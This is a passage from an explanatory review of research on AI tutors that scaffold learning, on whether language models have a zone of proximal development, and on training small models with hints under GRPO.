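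Two of their proposals for future benchmarks seem more useful. One is to publish the answer that would get a perfect score, so that readers can see when a benchmark rewards a bad lesson, such as the same activity five times. The other is to give the tutor two learners who differ in only one respect and score how its choice changes between them. This would catch tutors that can pass most current tests by giving everyone the same good hint.

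## Do students learn more from AI tutors that scaffold?

Students' unassisted performance is a better test of a tutor than judges' ratings, because a tutor can be rated highly without teaching anything. In trials with people, students whose tutor made them do the work usually did slightly better on that test than students whose tutor did it for them. The gain was often about a fifth of a standard deviation, but in most trials the groups differed in more than scaffolding, so scaffolding may not account for all of it.

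### What tutoring software achieved before chatbots

In 1984 the psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that one-to-one tutoring raised results by two standard deviations, enough to lift an average student above 98% of an ordinary class. Designers of tutoring software tried for decades to match that figure. In *The Relative Effectiveness of Human Tutoring, Intelligent Tutoring Systems, and Other Tutoring Systems* (2011), the computer scientist Kurt VanLehn reviewed experiments published between 1975 and 2010 and found that human tutors raised results by about 0.79 standard deviations compared with no tutoring. He thought Bloom's figure was higher partly because the tutored students had to reach a higher standard on each unit before moving on.

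Tutoring programs that judged only the final answer raised results by 0.31 standard deviations. Programs that gave feedback and hints on each step raised them by 0.76, almost as much as human tutors did. Programs that also questioned students about the reasoning within a step did no better (0.40). VanLehn concluded that tutoring works mainly through feedback and scaffolding, which keep students working on a problem until they have fixed their own mistakes.

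So a chatbot that matched the best older software would be doing well. The comparison needs care because experimenters often write tests to fit their own lessons, and these tests show larger effects than general exams do.

### Asking against telling

The newest experiment comes closest to isolating scaffolding. Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, taught 400 American adults to write equations for fences. They admitted only people who had just got such a problem wrong. Everyone worked on the same three practice problems, and the groups differed only in what happened after each attempt:

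- Correct answer: participants saw whether they were right, and the correct equation.
- Generic explanation: they also saw a diagram and a prepared account of why that equation is right.
- Personalized explanation: those who were wrong also got two or three sentences about their own mistake, written on the spot by Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model.
- Socratic tutoring: the same model asked questions that led towards the answer, and gave the answer only after six replies without success.

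In one problem, a dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard, and one side has a 10-foot gate that needs no fence. The expected answer is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. One participant started with x + 2y = 500. The tutor asked for the perimeter of a plain rectangle with no gate, which the participant gave correctly. When the tutor brought the gate back, the participant removed a whole side. The tutor asked whether the gate took up the entire side or just ten feet, and the participant wrote the correct equation. The tutor first simplified the task and then marked its critical feature, two forms of scaffolding that Wood, Bruner and Ross described.

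On harder versions of the practised problems, which all students attempted without help, the Socratic group scored 9 percentage points higher than the two explanation groups. This difference of 0.24 standard deviations would move an average student to about the 59th percentile. The researchers had publicly registered a prediction that Socratic tutoring would not help, so they were unlikely to be looking for this result. But the difference only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the Socratic group did no better on the two other test questions, one with a missing side and one that combined several features.

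The Socratic lessons also took 13.3 minutes on average, against about 7 for the explanation groups. No explanation group spent the extra six minutes practising on more problems, so the experiment can show only that questions plus extra time beat explanations. It also had no group that got questions regardless of what they had written, so it compared asking with telling but did not test whether the tutor has to adjust to the student.

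Personalized explanations did no better than generic ones, and neither clearly beat just showing the correct equation. This counts against the idea that language models help mainly by explaining each student's particular mistake. People in the Socratic group corrected 131 of their 206 mistakes during the conversation, and those who corrected more of their mistakes did better on the test, though they may have been better at algebra to begin with.

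The Socratic group also found the lesson less frustrating than the explanation groups did. In CoMeT's study, by contrast, the tutor that only asked questions was the most frustrating of the three. This might be because CoMeT's users had a program to build and the questions slowed them down, while Asher and colleagues' participants knew they were there to learn and take a test.

### Better practice and worse exams

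Unrestricted AI help can improve students' practice but harm their later performance. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known demonstration of this, a study of nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. According to the Hechinger Report, teachers reviewed a maths topic with the whole class in the autumn of 2023. Classrooms were then randomly assigned to practise with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT; with GPT Tutor, which gave hints but withheld the answer; or with only textbooks and notes. Everyone then took an exam without AI.

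| | Practice grades, compared with textbook group | Exam grades without AI, compared with textbook group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

Students with GPT Base often relied on it for answers and then did worse alone. GPT Tutor's hints removed most of this harm, but *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) notes that students learned no more with them than from a textbook. The large lead that GPT Tutor students had during practice was gone by the exam.

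The two chatbots differed in more than how readily they gave answers. Both ran on GPT-4, which at the time got only about half of these problems right, but only GPT Tutor's instructions included the correct solution to each problem and teachers' notes on common mistakes. Some of the difference in their effects may therefore come from accurate material, not from hints.

Unrestricted AI help does not always harm learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT (GPT-4o) without restrictions. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, they scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than the other students, and a week later they scored 0.21 higher.

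Two features of this experiment may explain the contrast with Turkey. Students could finish early, but most used the full 35 minutes, and those with ChatGPT studied for about as long on average as those without it. Students also knew that they would be tested and that their results affected what they might be paid. Most of those with ChatGPT used it to explain ideas, and as a group they spent a little less of their time writing and a little more reading.

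Contractor and Reyes read the conversations and sorted the students by how they had used ChatGPT. Those who asked for explanations were still ahead of the group without AI a week later. Those who had ChatGPT write for them had much better essays on the first day, but a week later, working alone, their essays and test scores were no better than anyone else's. This fits the idea that AI can become a crutch, but the evidence is weak because only 9% of the students who used AI, about seven people, were in this group, and they had chosen to work that way.

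Experiments that assign students to different ways of using the same AI are more informative. Contractor and Reyes found six, including the Turkish one, and compared later test scores:

| How the researchers steered students | Gain on the later test, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| A tutoring prompt that held back answers (Turkey) | 0.18 |
| Written guidance on using AI | 0.22 |
| A fixed sequence of prompts | 0.78 |
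| A requirement to take notes | 0.13 to 0.14 |
| A scaffolded tutor, compared with ChatGPT | No clear difference |
| Written guidance, in a second experiment | No clear difference |

Four of the six favour steering, and all but one of the gains are modest. The interventions are also quite different, and few people would call one of them, taking notes while using a chatbot, scaffolding.

*Beyond Access* (2026), a smaller study of undergraduate statistics, shows that practice scores can reveal little about learning. Students with a guided AI tutor did no better in practice than those with an unrestricted one or none. But on the fourth quiz, taken without help, they scored 23 points higher than students without AI and 16 points higher than students with unrestricted AI. However, the researchers grouped students by what they actually did rather than by assigned group, which undoes the benefit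 of random assignment, and there was no clear difference on the final exam.

### Students who don't ask

The Turkish students had to practise in class with whatever tool they had, but in ordinary use students can ignore a tutor, and most do. Asher and colleagues describe a two-year randomized trial of Khanmigo, the AI tutor from the education charity Khan Academy, in 18 middle schools. Almost every student tried it, but the typical student wrote to it on only a third of the days they practised, and used it in 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

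With Khanmigo, scores on standardized tests rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year. Khan Academy exercises without the AI give about 0.10 for the same amount of use, and human tutoring gives 0.32 in an analysis of 36 studies. These results don't show that Khanmigo's questions are bad, because so few students answered them. The Khanmigo figures look much like what Wood feared would happen with programs that wait for students to ask for help.

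One remedy is to step in after every mistake, as the fence tutor did. That may be harder to sustain in a school over two years than with paid adults in one short session. Another is to leave the chatbot as it is and give students better problems. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. All the students had the same lessons and chatbot, which tended not to give answers to anyone who had not made an effort. A random half worked through problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the other half, a program chose the difficulty of each next problem from four levels.

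Bayesian knowledge tracing, which updates an estimate of mastery after each right or wrong answer, would have failed here. Beginners rarely write a working program at the first attempt, often because of a typing mistake, so it would conclude that nobody ever learned anything. The new program instead estimates a student's starting level, the highest level they are likely to reach, and how fast they learn. It works like this:

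1. It keeps many guesses about these three numbers, each with a probability.
2. After each problem, a language model judges how many serious attempts the student made and how good their questions to the chatbot were. The program makes the guesses that fit this evidence more probable.
3. It simulates many possible sequences of problems, finds the one after which the student should do best, and sets the first problem in it.
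4. It repeats all this after the next problem.

Among the 770 students analysed, those given chosen problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken in person without AI. The researchers describe this as equal to as much as six to nine months of schooling by some estimates, but such conversions are loose. The groups differed only in the choice of problems, so the trial doesn't test how to help with a problem. It does support Luckin and du Boulay's view that a tutor also has to set work at the right distance from what the learner can already do. It is probably the best evidence for using something like the zone of proximal development in software, at least if the zone is read simply as being about tasks.

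### AI tutors against teachers and human tutors

*AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (2025), by Greg Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues, reports a trial with 194 physics students at Harvard. Each student learned one topic at home with an AI tutor built on GPT-4 and another in an active-learning class, where students solve problems in groups while the teachers move between them. On tests taken right after each lesson, the typical gain with the AI tutor was more than twice the gain from the class, and most students spent less time on the AI lesson.

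The tutor scaffolded carefully, with instructions to go one step at a time and not give away whole solutions, and it had the correct solutions to work from. But the students who used it also worked alone, at home and at their own pace, and it was new to them, any of which might have helped. The researchers did not compare it with an AI tutor that simply explained, so the trial is good evidence for the well-designed lesson as a whole but weak evidence for any one part of the design, including the scaffolding.

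*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial that Google's LearnLM team and the British maths platform Eedi ran with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five UK secondary schools. When a student got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform gave them either a written hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. The table shows the share who then answered correctly.

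| Help after a mistake | Same question again | First question of the next unit |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, supervised by a human tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

The large gap in the first column shrinks in the second, which is the better measure of learning because students answered that question before getting any help with it. On this measure, LearnLM did 5.5 percentage points better than the human tutors, with a plausible range from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better.

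A human tutor read each of LearnLM's messages before the student saw it and edited or rewrote about a quarter of them, so the trial did not test LearnLM alone. The most common reason for a change, in 44% of these cases, was the pace of the conversation. One tutor described the AI continuing to ask why an answer was right when the child already understood and wanted to leave, an example of the difficulty of judging when to stop helping as well as when to step in.

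Contractor and Reyes also describe a larger trial by the LearnLM team in Sierra Leone, in which 48 classes either used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks or had their usual lessons. The students who used Gemini scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on a test taken without AI.

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), the biggest comparison of AI tutors with human tutors, involved 2,383 people preparing for the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate school. Each person took a test, then spent an hour with an AI tutor, with a human tutor on a video call, or watching videos about something else, and then took a second test without help. Those with an AI tutor gained about 6 percentage points more than those who watched the videos, or between one and two more correct answers out of 27. They gained 0.6 points less than those with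 a human tutor, a difference small enough for the researchers to call the two equivalent. The equivalence held for the maths questions taken separately but not for the verbal ones. The cheapest AI tutor cost under seven cents a session.

Northcutt and colleagues deliberately gave the models short instructions and little supporting software, so these gains came without any rule for adjusting help. They also counted how often each tutor did six things that good teachers do, such as asking for an explanation, and Anthropic's models did them most often. But among the strongest quarter of the maths students, those taught by Google's Gemini models had four of the five highest average gains. That comparison is exploratory, but it is another reason not to judge a tutor by how much its conversations look like good teaching.

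Few of these trials isolate scaffolding. The table shows what each one actually compares.

| Trial | Model | What differed between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Asher and colleagues | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Questions or explanations, and the time spent |
| Bastani and colleagues | GPT-4 | Hints or answers, and access to correct solutions |
| Chung and colleagues | GPT-4o, to write the problems | Only the choice of problems |
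| Contractor and Reyes | GPT-4o | Access to ChatGPT, without scaffolding |
| Kestin and colleagues | GPT-4 | The whole lesson: tutor, place, pace and novelty |
| LearnLM team and Eedi | LearnLM | A conversation or a written hint, with human supervision |
| Northcutt and colleagues | 13 AI tutors in each section | An hour of tutoring or of unrelated videos |

Newer models have replaced nearly all of those in the table. This matters most for the Turkish trial, because a current model would rarely get a school maths problem wrong. It would explain better, but it would also make it easier for students to get answers without working them out. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools university experiments, found no significant difference in learning between ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, but that comparison is only weak evidence about current models.

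### What students keep when the tutor goes

Scaffolding is supposed to transfer responsibility to students, so a good tutor should change how they work after the scaffolding is removed. Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?*, looked for this change in a master's-level robotics course in Switzerland. For six weeks, students used one of two tutors built on GPT-5 in their programming labs. The Socratic tutor answered with reflective questions. The prompt-refinement tutor helped only after the student wrote a clear request that showed some reasoning, and it suggested two better versions if the request fell short. For the next three weeks, students worked on a project and could use the same chatbot without either restriction.

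In the first lab, students with the Socratic tutor completed less of the work than the other students. By the third lab they completed as much, and their scores rose 0.72 standard deviations more from the pre-test to the post-test. They had started that session 0.52 standard deviations lower and finished only about 0.20 ahead, so most of the extra improvement was catching up, and some of that could be chance.

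During the project, 13 of the 29 students from the Socratic group who used the open chatbot mostly asked it to help them understand things, compared with 4 of the 23 from the prompt-refinement group. Students from the prompt-refinement group were more likely to paste in errors and ask for a fix. Students may have picked up the habit of asking for help with understanding from the Socratic tutor and kept it when they used the open chatbot. Project teams with more students who asked for this kind of help did better in an oral exam.

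Students chose whether to use the chatbot in the project, and there was no group without a scaffolding tutor, so prompt refinement may have made students' habits worse while the Socratic tutor did nothing. Students preferred the prompt-refinement tutor and thought they learned more from it. They pasted nearly half of the improved prompts it suggested back in unchanged.

How students feel about their ability can also differ from what they can do. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the AI Tutor*, tested help from several AI agents at once, all running on GPT-5.2. Bob was a tutor who gave hints. Alice and Charlie were classmates who made planned mistakes. Alice understood the ideas but made arithmetic errors, while Charlie calculated correctly but got the ideas wrong. For example, if asked for the average speed of a round trip at 30 miles an hour one way and 50 back, Charlie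 might say 40 instead of 37.5, overlooking that the slower half takes longer. Participants knew about these weaknesses beforehand, so they could decide whom to believe.

The 315 participants tried two maths problems and discussed each for up to five minutes with the tutor, Bob, with the two classmates, or with all three, except for one group that had no discussion. They then played Tetris for a minute and worked on two similar problems alone. People who had both Bob and the classmates did best. Those with only the classmates got about 48% right, less than either group with Bob. People with no help got about 42% right, but the difference between them and the classmates-only group could be chance.

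The classmates raised people's confidence more than the tutor alone did, even though people learned less from them. Watching someone else get a problem wrong may make it seem less intimidating. That could help a student who has given up on maths but hurt one who stops revising too early.

A second experiment, in which 247 people wrote short essays, found a similar pattern. People wrote better essays with one AI assistant or with two (Claude and ChatGPT, each with its own role) than with none. Those with one assistant were the least confident about writing alone later, while those with two were nearly as confident as people who had no AI. The participants did not go on to write another essay without help, so the experiment does not show whether their confidence was justified. The maths experiment was smaller than planned. The researchers estimated that they needed around 600 people to detect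 differences of five percentage points and recruited 614, but about half failed checks meant to catch bots and careless answers.

### Chess grandmasters as learners

All the learners so far were beginners in their subject. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2025), Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues asked whether AlphaZero could teach some of the world's best chess players something new. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. It does not use language, so nobody could learn its chess knowledge by asking it questions.

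So the researchers looked for concepts inside AlphaZero. Before each move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations, and its network produces a long list of numbers for every position it considers. The researchers searched for a small set of these numbers whose weighted sum was always higher along the line AlphaZero preferred than along the lines it rejected. Each such set was a candidate concept, a pattern that AlphaZero seemed to play towards.

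Most candidates would mean nothing to a person, so the researchers first checked whether each one could be taught to another network:

1. They collected positions in which the concept was strongly present.
2. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero from partway through its training, one that rarely chose the same moves as the finished version in these positions.
3. They trained this weaker player on some of the positions, so that its choice of moves came closer to the finished version's.
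4. They tested it on other positions with the same concept. If it now agreed with the finished version more often, the examples had taught it something general, and the researchers kept the concept.

They also dropped concepts that they could describe well using patterns from human games, since grandmasters would probably know those already.

Four leading grandmasters then each chose moves in a set of positions, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for them, and faced new positions that used the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set. Some of AlphaZero's moves went against ordinary chess principles, for instance by giving up material for an advantage that appeared only much later.

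The sample was tiny, with four grandmasters solving a few puzzles each, and no group practised without seeing AlphaZero's lines. The grandmasters may have improved by getting used to the kind of puzzle, or the second set may have been easier. The help involved almost no scaffolding, because everyone saw the same lines and nobody got a hint. The researchers did adjust the material by choosing concepts that a weaker neural network had managed to learn from examples, but a concept that a network can pick up from a few positions may still be out of reach for a person.

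## Does a language model have a zone of proximal development?

In the trials with students, the language model gave the help. Some researchers have put the model in the student's place and measured what it can do with help that it can't do alone.

### Worked examples as help

In-context learning means that a model does better at a task because of examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Suppose a prompt contains four film reviews, each labeled "positive" or "negative", and a fifth with no label. The model continues the pattern and labels the fifth.

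Cui and Sachan (2025), in *Investigating the Zone of Proximal Development of Language Models for In-Context Learning*, treat such examples as scaffolding. They sort questions into three groups for each model:

- Solved alone: the model answers correctly with no examples.
- Solved only with examples: this group is the model's zone of proximal development.
- Failed either way.

If F is the score for an answer and τ (tau) is the pass mark, a question is in the zone when

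F(answer alone) < τ and F(answer with examples) > τ.

A model may fail a question with one set of examples and solve it with another, so the size of the zone depends on who picks the examples. Cui and Sachan wanted to know what the best examples could do. For each question they built a set of eight:

1. They collected solved questions that resembled the new question or its correct answer, and added some that did not.
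2. They tried each one in the prompt and kept the one that made the correct answer most probable.
3. They repeated this, with the chosen examples in place, until they had eight.

Nobody could use this method to answer a new question, because it needs the correct answer. Cui and Sachan consider the resulting zone an underestimate, since better examples may exist. But the method might also overestimate the zone. In one of their two tests, the model decides whether a text is for, against or neutral towards something. Eight examples that all have the answer "against" might make a model answer "against" regardless of what the text says, and the search doesn't exclude such sets. The model could then get the question right without understanding the text any better.

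They tested eight of Meta's Llama models on 1,319 school maths problems and 6,703 of these texts. With the best examples, a model with 8 billion weights came close on maths to the two models with 70 billion. A more ordinary method, which picks the most similar examples without looking at the answer, fell about 20% short of the ideal on average.

The zones also differed between models. Cui and Sachan measured the overlap between two models' sets of questions as the number of shared questions divided by the size of the smaller set. On maths, the average overlap was 0.84 for questions solved alone and 0.58 for questions in the zone. Part of that difference may come from set size, because two models that each solved a random 80% of the questions would already overlap by about 0.8. Still, examples that suit one model may not suit another.

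### A hundred invented questions

In a hypothetical test, a model attempts 100 questions, first without examples, then with ordinary examples similar to each question, and then with the best examples anyone can find.

| What happens | Questions |
|---|---|
| Right alone, and still right with ordinary examples | 54 |
| Right alone, but wrong with ordinary examples | 6 |
| Wrong alone, right with ordinary examples | 10 |
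| Wrong alone, right only with the best examples | 8 |
| Wrong either way | 22 |

Under Cui and Sachan's definition, the model solves 60 questions alone, has 18 in its zone and fails 22 with or without examples. The 60 include six that the model gets wrong when given examples. Cui and Sachan count these as solved alone because they want to describe what happens with ideal help.

The model scores 60 with no examples. Ordinary examples on every question raise the score only to 64, because the model gains 10 points on questions it had missed but loses 6 on questions it had answered correctly. Giving ordinary examples only where they help would raise the score to 70, and giving the best examples only where they help would raise it to 78.

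Real losses can be much larger. In Cui and Sachan's tests, ordinary examples turned right answers into wrong ones on up to 14% of the maths problems and 18% of the texts. For one of the 70-billion-parameter models, the examples did more harm than good.

Even correct examples can mislead a model. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave models 32 labelled sentences and then asked whether a new one was positive or negative. They edited some of the examples to reverse their meaning, such as by changing "I can say" to "I can't say", and corrected the labels to match. With all 32 examples edited, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 98.2% to 66.0%. The many reversals in the prompt seem to have made the model more likely to treat new sentences as reversed too.

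Examples can also lower accuracy by making the prompt too long. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), replacing random examples with ones retrieved from the training data cut accuracy from 68.1% to 26.5%. The retrieved examples were much longer, and using fewer of them to return the prompt to its original length brought accuracy back to about 68%.

Examples, good or bad, affect stronger models less. The edited sentences had almost no effect on the largest Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models that Qiu and colleagues tested. On their medium-difficulty logic puzzles, eight ordinary examples raised Llama-3.1-8B from 57.3% to 72.9%, but raised Gemma-4-31B only from 90.2% to 91.5%. On the hard puzzles, Gemma-4-31B did slightly worse with examples (85.9%) than without (87.3%). *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that worked examples no longer improved strong models' reasoning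 in maths, though they might still help weaker ones.

The Llama models that Cui and Sachan tested are now old. A current model solves nearly all school maths problems alone, so very few of them would be in its zone. Its zone would have to contain harder questions, and eight worked examples may not help much with those.

### Predicting which questions examples will help

To give examples only where they help, someone has to predict the zone of a new question. Cui and Sachan adapted item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is. In simplified form, their version is

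chance of a correct answer = σ(s − d + g × h).

Here s is how well the model's skills match those the question needs, d is the question's difficulty, and h is how much examples help this model with this question. The switch g is 0 without examples and 1 with them. The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. If s is 1, d is 2 and h is 2, the model's chance of answering correctly is σ(−1), or 27%, without examples and σ(1), or 73%, with them, so the question is probably in the zone. A small neural network estimates the parts of these values that depend on the question from its wording, so the method can work on questions that no model has tried.

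Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the method rated the right one more likely to be correct 86% of the time on maths and 80% on the texts, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of these pairs are easy to rank because the pool mixes strong models with weak ones. For answers with examples alone, the figures were 82% and 66%. Cui and Sachan suggest that success on the texts depends more on which examples the model gets, and the method doesn't take those into account.

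Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Easier to Judge than to Find*, replaced the yes-or-no zone with a success rate. They gave Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B the same test questions, each with 1,000 random sets of examples, and sorted the questions into four levels by how often the model succeeded. At the hardest level, examples almost never worked. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, 25.8% of questions were at that level for Llama and 9.9% for Qwen.

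If a question counts as inside the zone whenever some set of examples leads the model to a correct answer, the edge of the zone depends partly on how many sets the researcher tries. Suppose 3% of random sets work. A researcher who tries one set will probably put the question outside the zone, but one who tries 100 has a 95% chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰) of finding a set that works. Using the success rate avoids this problem, but Wang and colleagues' easiest level includes many questions that the model gets wrong without examples, so it mixes questions the model can solve alone with questions in the zone.

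They also trained a program to predict a question's level from its text, with accuracy ranging from 48.5% to 88.7%. Accuracy was highest for Llama's questions on sorting film-review sentences, but 94% of those were at the easiest level, so always guessing "easiest" would have done better.

### Giving examples selectively

Cui and Sachan used their predictions to decide when to include examples. A question got examples only if the model's predicted chance of answering it correctly was below one threshold without examples and above another with them. In the invented set, suppose this rule selects 30 questions: 8 of the 10 that ordinary examples help, 2 of the 6 that they spoil, and 20 where they make no difference. The model then scores 60 + 8 − 2 = 66, compared with 64 when it always gets examples, and it reads 240 examples instead of 800.

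On the maths problems, giving the model examples only on selected questions was at least as accurate as giving them on every question for six of the eight models, and it left less text to process. These results somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because Cui and Sachan tried thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99 and reported the best combinations. Someone who had to fix the thresholds in advance would probably gain less. The evidence is stronger for the reduction in text than for the gain in accuracy.

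They also used the predictions to order training data, a form of help that changes the model's weights. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 1,000 maths problems, starting with the third that had the largest predicted gain from examples and then adding the other two thirds in turn. In most cases the model learned faster and performed better in the end than with a random order, though they show the improvement only as a graph. In a separate training run, questions the model failed with or without examples were the hardest to learn, and those it solved alone were the easiest. This fits the idea that help in the prompt identifies questions that are ready for training.

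### Agent K's graded subtasks

Agent K competes on Kaggle, a website that hosts contests to build the most accurate predictions from a set of data. Its developers first described it in November 2024. The revised paper of September 2025, *Kolb-Based Experiential Learning for Generalist Agents with Human-Level Kaggle Data Science Performance* (Grosnit, 2024), presents it in Vygotsky's terms. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-72B, a language model whose weights stayed the same throughout.

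Grosnit and colleagues observed that such an agent often fails when it has to write a whole solution from scratch but can succeed when the task comes in stages with a test after each. They treat the tasks between those two points as the agent's zone. The stages work like this:

1. The agent reads a summary of the competition and the current stage, such as making a file that lists every image with its identifier.
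2. It plans the stage and writes code for it.
3. An automatic test runs the code. For the image list, it might check that there is an identifier column, that every image exists and that nothing appears twice.
4. If the test fails, the agent gets the error message, works out what went wrong and tries again. If the test passes, it moves to the next stage.

In the later stages, the agent builds and combines prediction models, using tools that do some of the work. It then summarises what it did and enters an open-ended phase with no stages, where it writes and improves complete solutions with its summaries in the prompt.

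Across 81 competitions, Agent K's results would have earned 9 gold, 8 silver and 12 bronze medals under Kaggle's rules. Eight of these, 4 gold and 4 silver, were in competitions that awarded medals. It ranked in the top 18% of 7,311 people who had entered at least three of the same competitions. The comparison with people favored the agent, because many competitions were years old and it could use prediction models that human entrants did not have. Without those models it would have won 19 of the 29 medals. These results, from the 2025 revision, were strong for an agent at the time but are little evidence of what agents can do now.

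It matters more whether the stages left the agent better off once they ended. Grosnit and colleagues compared it with an agent that used the same language model but skipped the stages. After an equal amount of open-ended work, the staged agent, which had summaries, ranked 19% higher on average. But it had already spent the same amount of time in the stages. When the other agent got that extra time too, the gap shrank to about 5%, which could easily be chance (p = 0.26). So the stages were about as useful as the same number of hours of unguided work.

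### A different zone for each kind of help

A language model has a different zone for each kind of help it can receive. Cui and Sachan's zone contains the questions a model cannot answer alone but can answer when given eight worked examples. Agent K's contains the tasks a model can complete only with the help of stages, tests and ready-made tools, though Grosnit and colleagues used this idea to design the agent and did not measure where the zone ends. A model could fail a data-science task with eight examples and complete it in stages, which would put the task outside Cui and Sachan's zone but inside Agent K's.

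The measured size of a model's zone can depend on the kind of help it gets, even on the same task. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) compares written descriptions of a task with worked examples. The model Qwen3.5 9B stopped improving after about 32 examples, and its error never got as low as it did with a description. Measuring its zone with examples alone would have underestimated it. Vygotsky's examiner might likewise get different results from a child with a leading question than with a demonstration, but Vygotsky reported the zone as a single number of years.

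Some researchers leave help out of the definition. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ZPD Detector*, estimate the chance p that a model will get a training question right alone, and score the question p × (1 − p). The score is highest, at 0.25, when p is 50%, and falls to 0.09 when p is 90%. This is a reasonable way to choose training questions of medium difficulty, but it does not measure a zone, because Vygotsky's two children, who could do the same things alone but very different things with help, would get identical scores.

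Neither worked examples nor Agent K's stages have produced a lasting improvement in the model. Without the examples, the score on the invented set goes back to 60. Agent K's summaries outlast the stages, but only as text in its prompt, and without them the language model is no better than before. Vygotsky expected a child to do alone tomorrow what the child does with help today, so it is doubtful that "development" is the right word here. *LLMs and the ZPD* (2026) argues that language models still have to be taught to think with symbols.

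An agent could still improve usefully by keeping good notes, even if its weights never change. To test this, Grosnit and colleagues could let Agent K keep its summaries from earlier competitions, enter it in new ones without the stages, and compare it with a copy that starts with no summaries.

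## How does one language model scaffold another during training?

The benefit of help during training can last after the help is removed, unlike the benefit of worked examples in a prompt. Several research groups now train a small model with hints, often written by a stronger model, and then measure success by how well the small model performs without them.

### Learning from answers a program can check

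Most of this work uses reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as maths problems with known solutions. The model makes several complete attempts, called rollouts, at each task. A rollout gets a reward of 1 if it reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise.

A common method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), then compares the rollouts for the same task with one another:

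advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one of eight rollouts succeeds, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the success has an advantage of 2.65 and each failure has an advantage of −0.38.

If all eight rollouts fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the task has no effect on the weights, even if one rollout was nearly right and another was nonsense. The same happens if all eight succeed. The model can therefore learn from a task only when some of its rollouts succeed and others fail.

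### The chance of a mixed group

Let p be the chance that a single rollout succeeds, and G the number of rollouts in a group. All of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G, and all of them succeed with probability p^G. The chance of a mixed group is whatever remains:

u(p) = 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G.

The formula comes from *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026). With eight rollouts, it gives these values:

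| Chance that one rollout succeeds | Chance of a mixed group |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.008 |
| 2% | 0.15 |
| 20% | 0.83 |
| 50% | 0.99 |
| 80% | 0.83 |
| 98% | 0.15 |

GRPO learns nothing from a task when all eight attempts receive the same reward. A hint that raises a model's success rate from 2% to 20% therefore makes the task more than five times as likely to affect training. A hint that raises it to 98% does not change that likelihood, because the model is now as likely to succeed on all eight attempts as it was to fail on all eight. This is a version of the assistance dilemma, but the cause is arithmetic, and the limit is stricter than in human tutoring, where a child can learn from watching someone else build the whole pyramid.

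The formula assumes that rollouts are independent and equally likely to succeed. This is close to true for a single task, since the program samples each rollout separately from the same model with the same prompt. The formula does not work with a success rate averaged over a class of tasks. A model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half has an average success rate of 50%, but none of its groups contain both successes and failures.

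The formula also omits what matters most, which is whether a change to the weights helps once the hint is gone. It gives only the chance that a task changes the weights. When a model succeeds with a hint, GRPO makes that solution more likely for the problem with the hint attached. Experiments are needed to show whether the model then does better on the problem without the hint.

### Hints prepared before training

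Researchers had already applied Bruner's version of scaffolding to reinforcement learning. In *The SocialAI School*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2023) built a set of simple grid worlds in which a program learns from scripted companions, and studied how a scaffolded environment affects its learning. They borrowed Bruner's idea of a caretaker who "gradually helps less and demands more of the child". The newer methods put the help in the text of the prompt.

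In *Scaf-GRPO*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave hints only on problems where every rollout had failed. A stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, had written three kinds of hint for each problem from its correct solution: one naming the concept or formula, one outlining a plan, and one giving a concrete calculation. Training worked like this:

1. For roughly the first 15% of training, the model got no hints, so that it could solve whatever it was going to learn to solve anyway.
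2. After that, if every rollout for a problem failed, the program added the most abstract hint and let the model try again.
3. It added more of the hint, and then more concrete hints, until a rollout succeeded.
4. That success replaced one of the failures, which made the group mixed.

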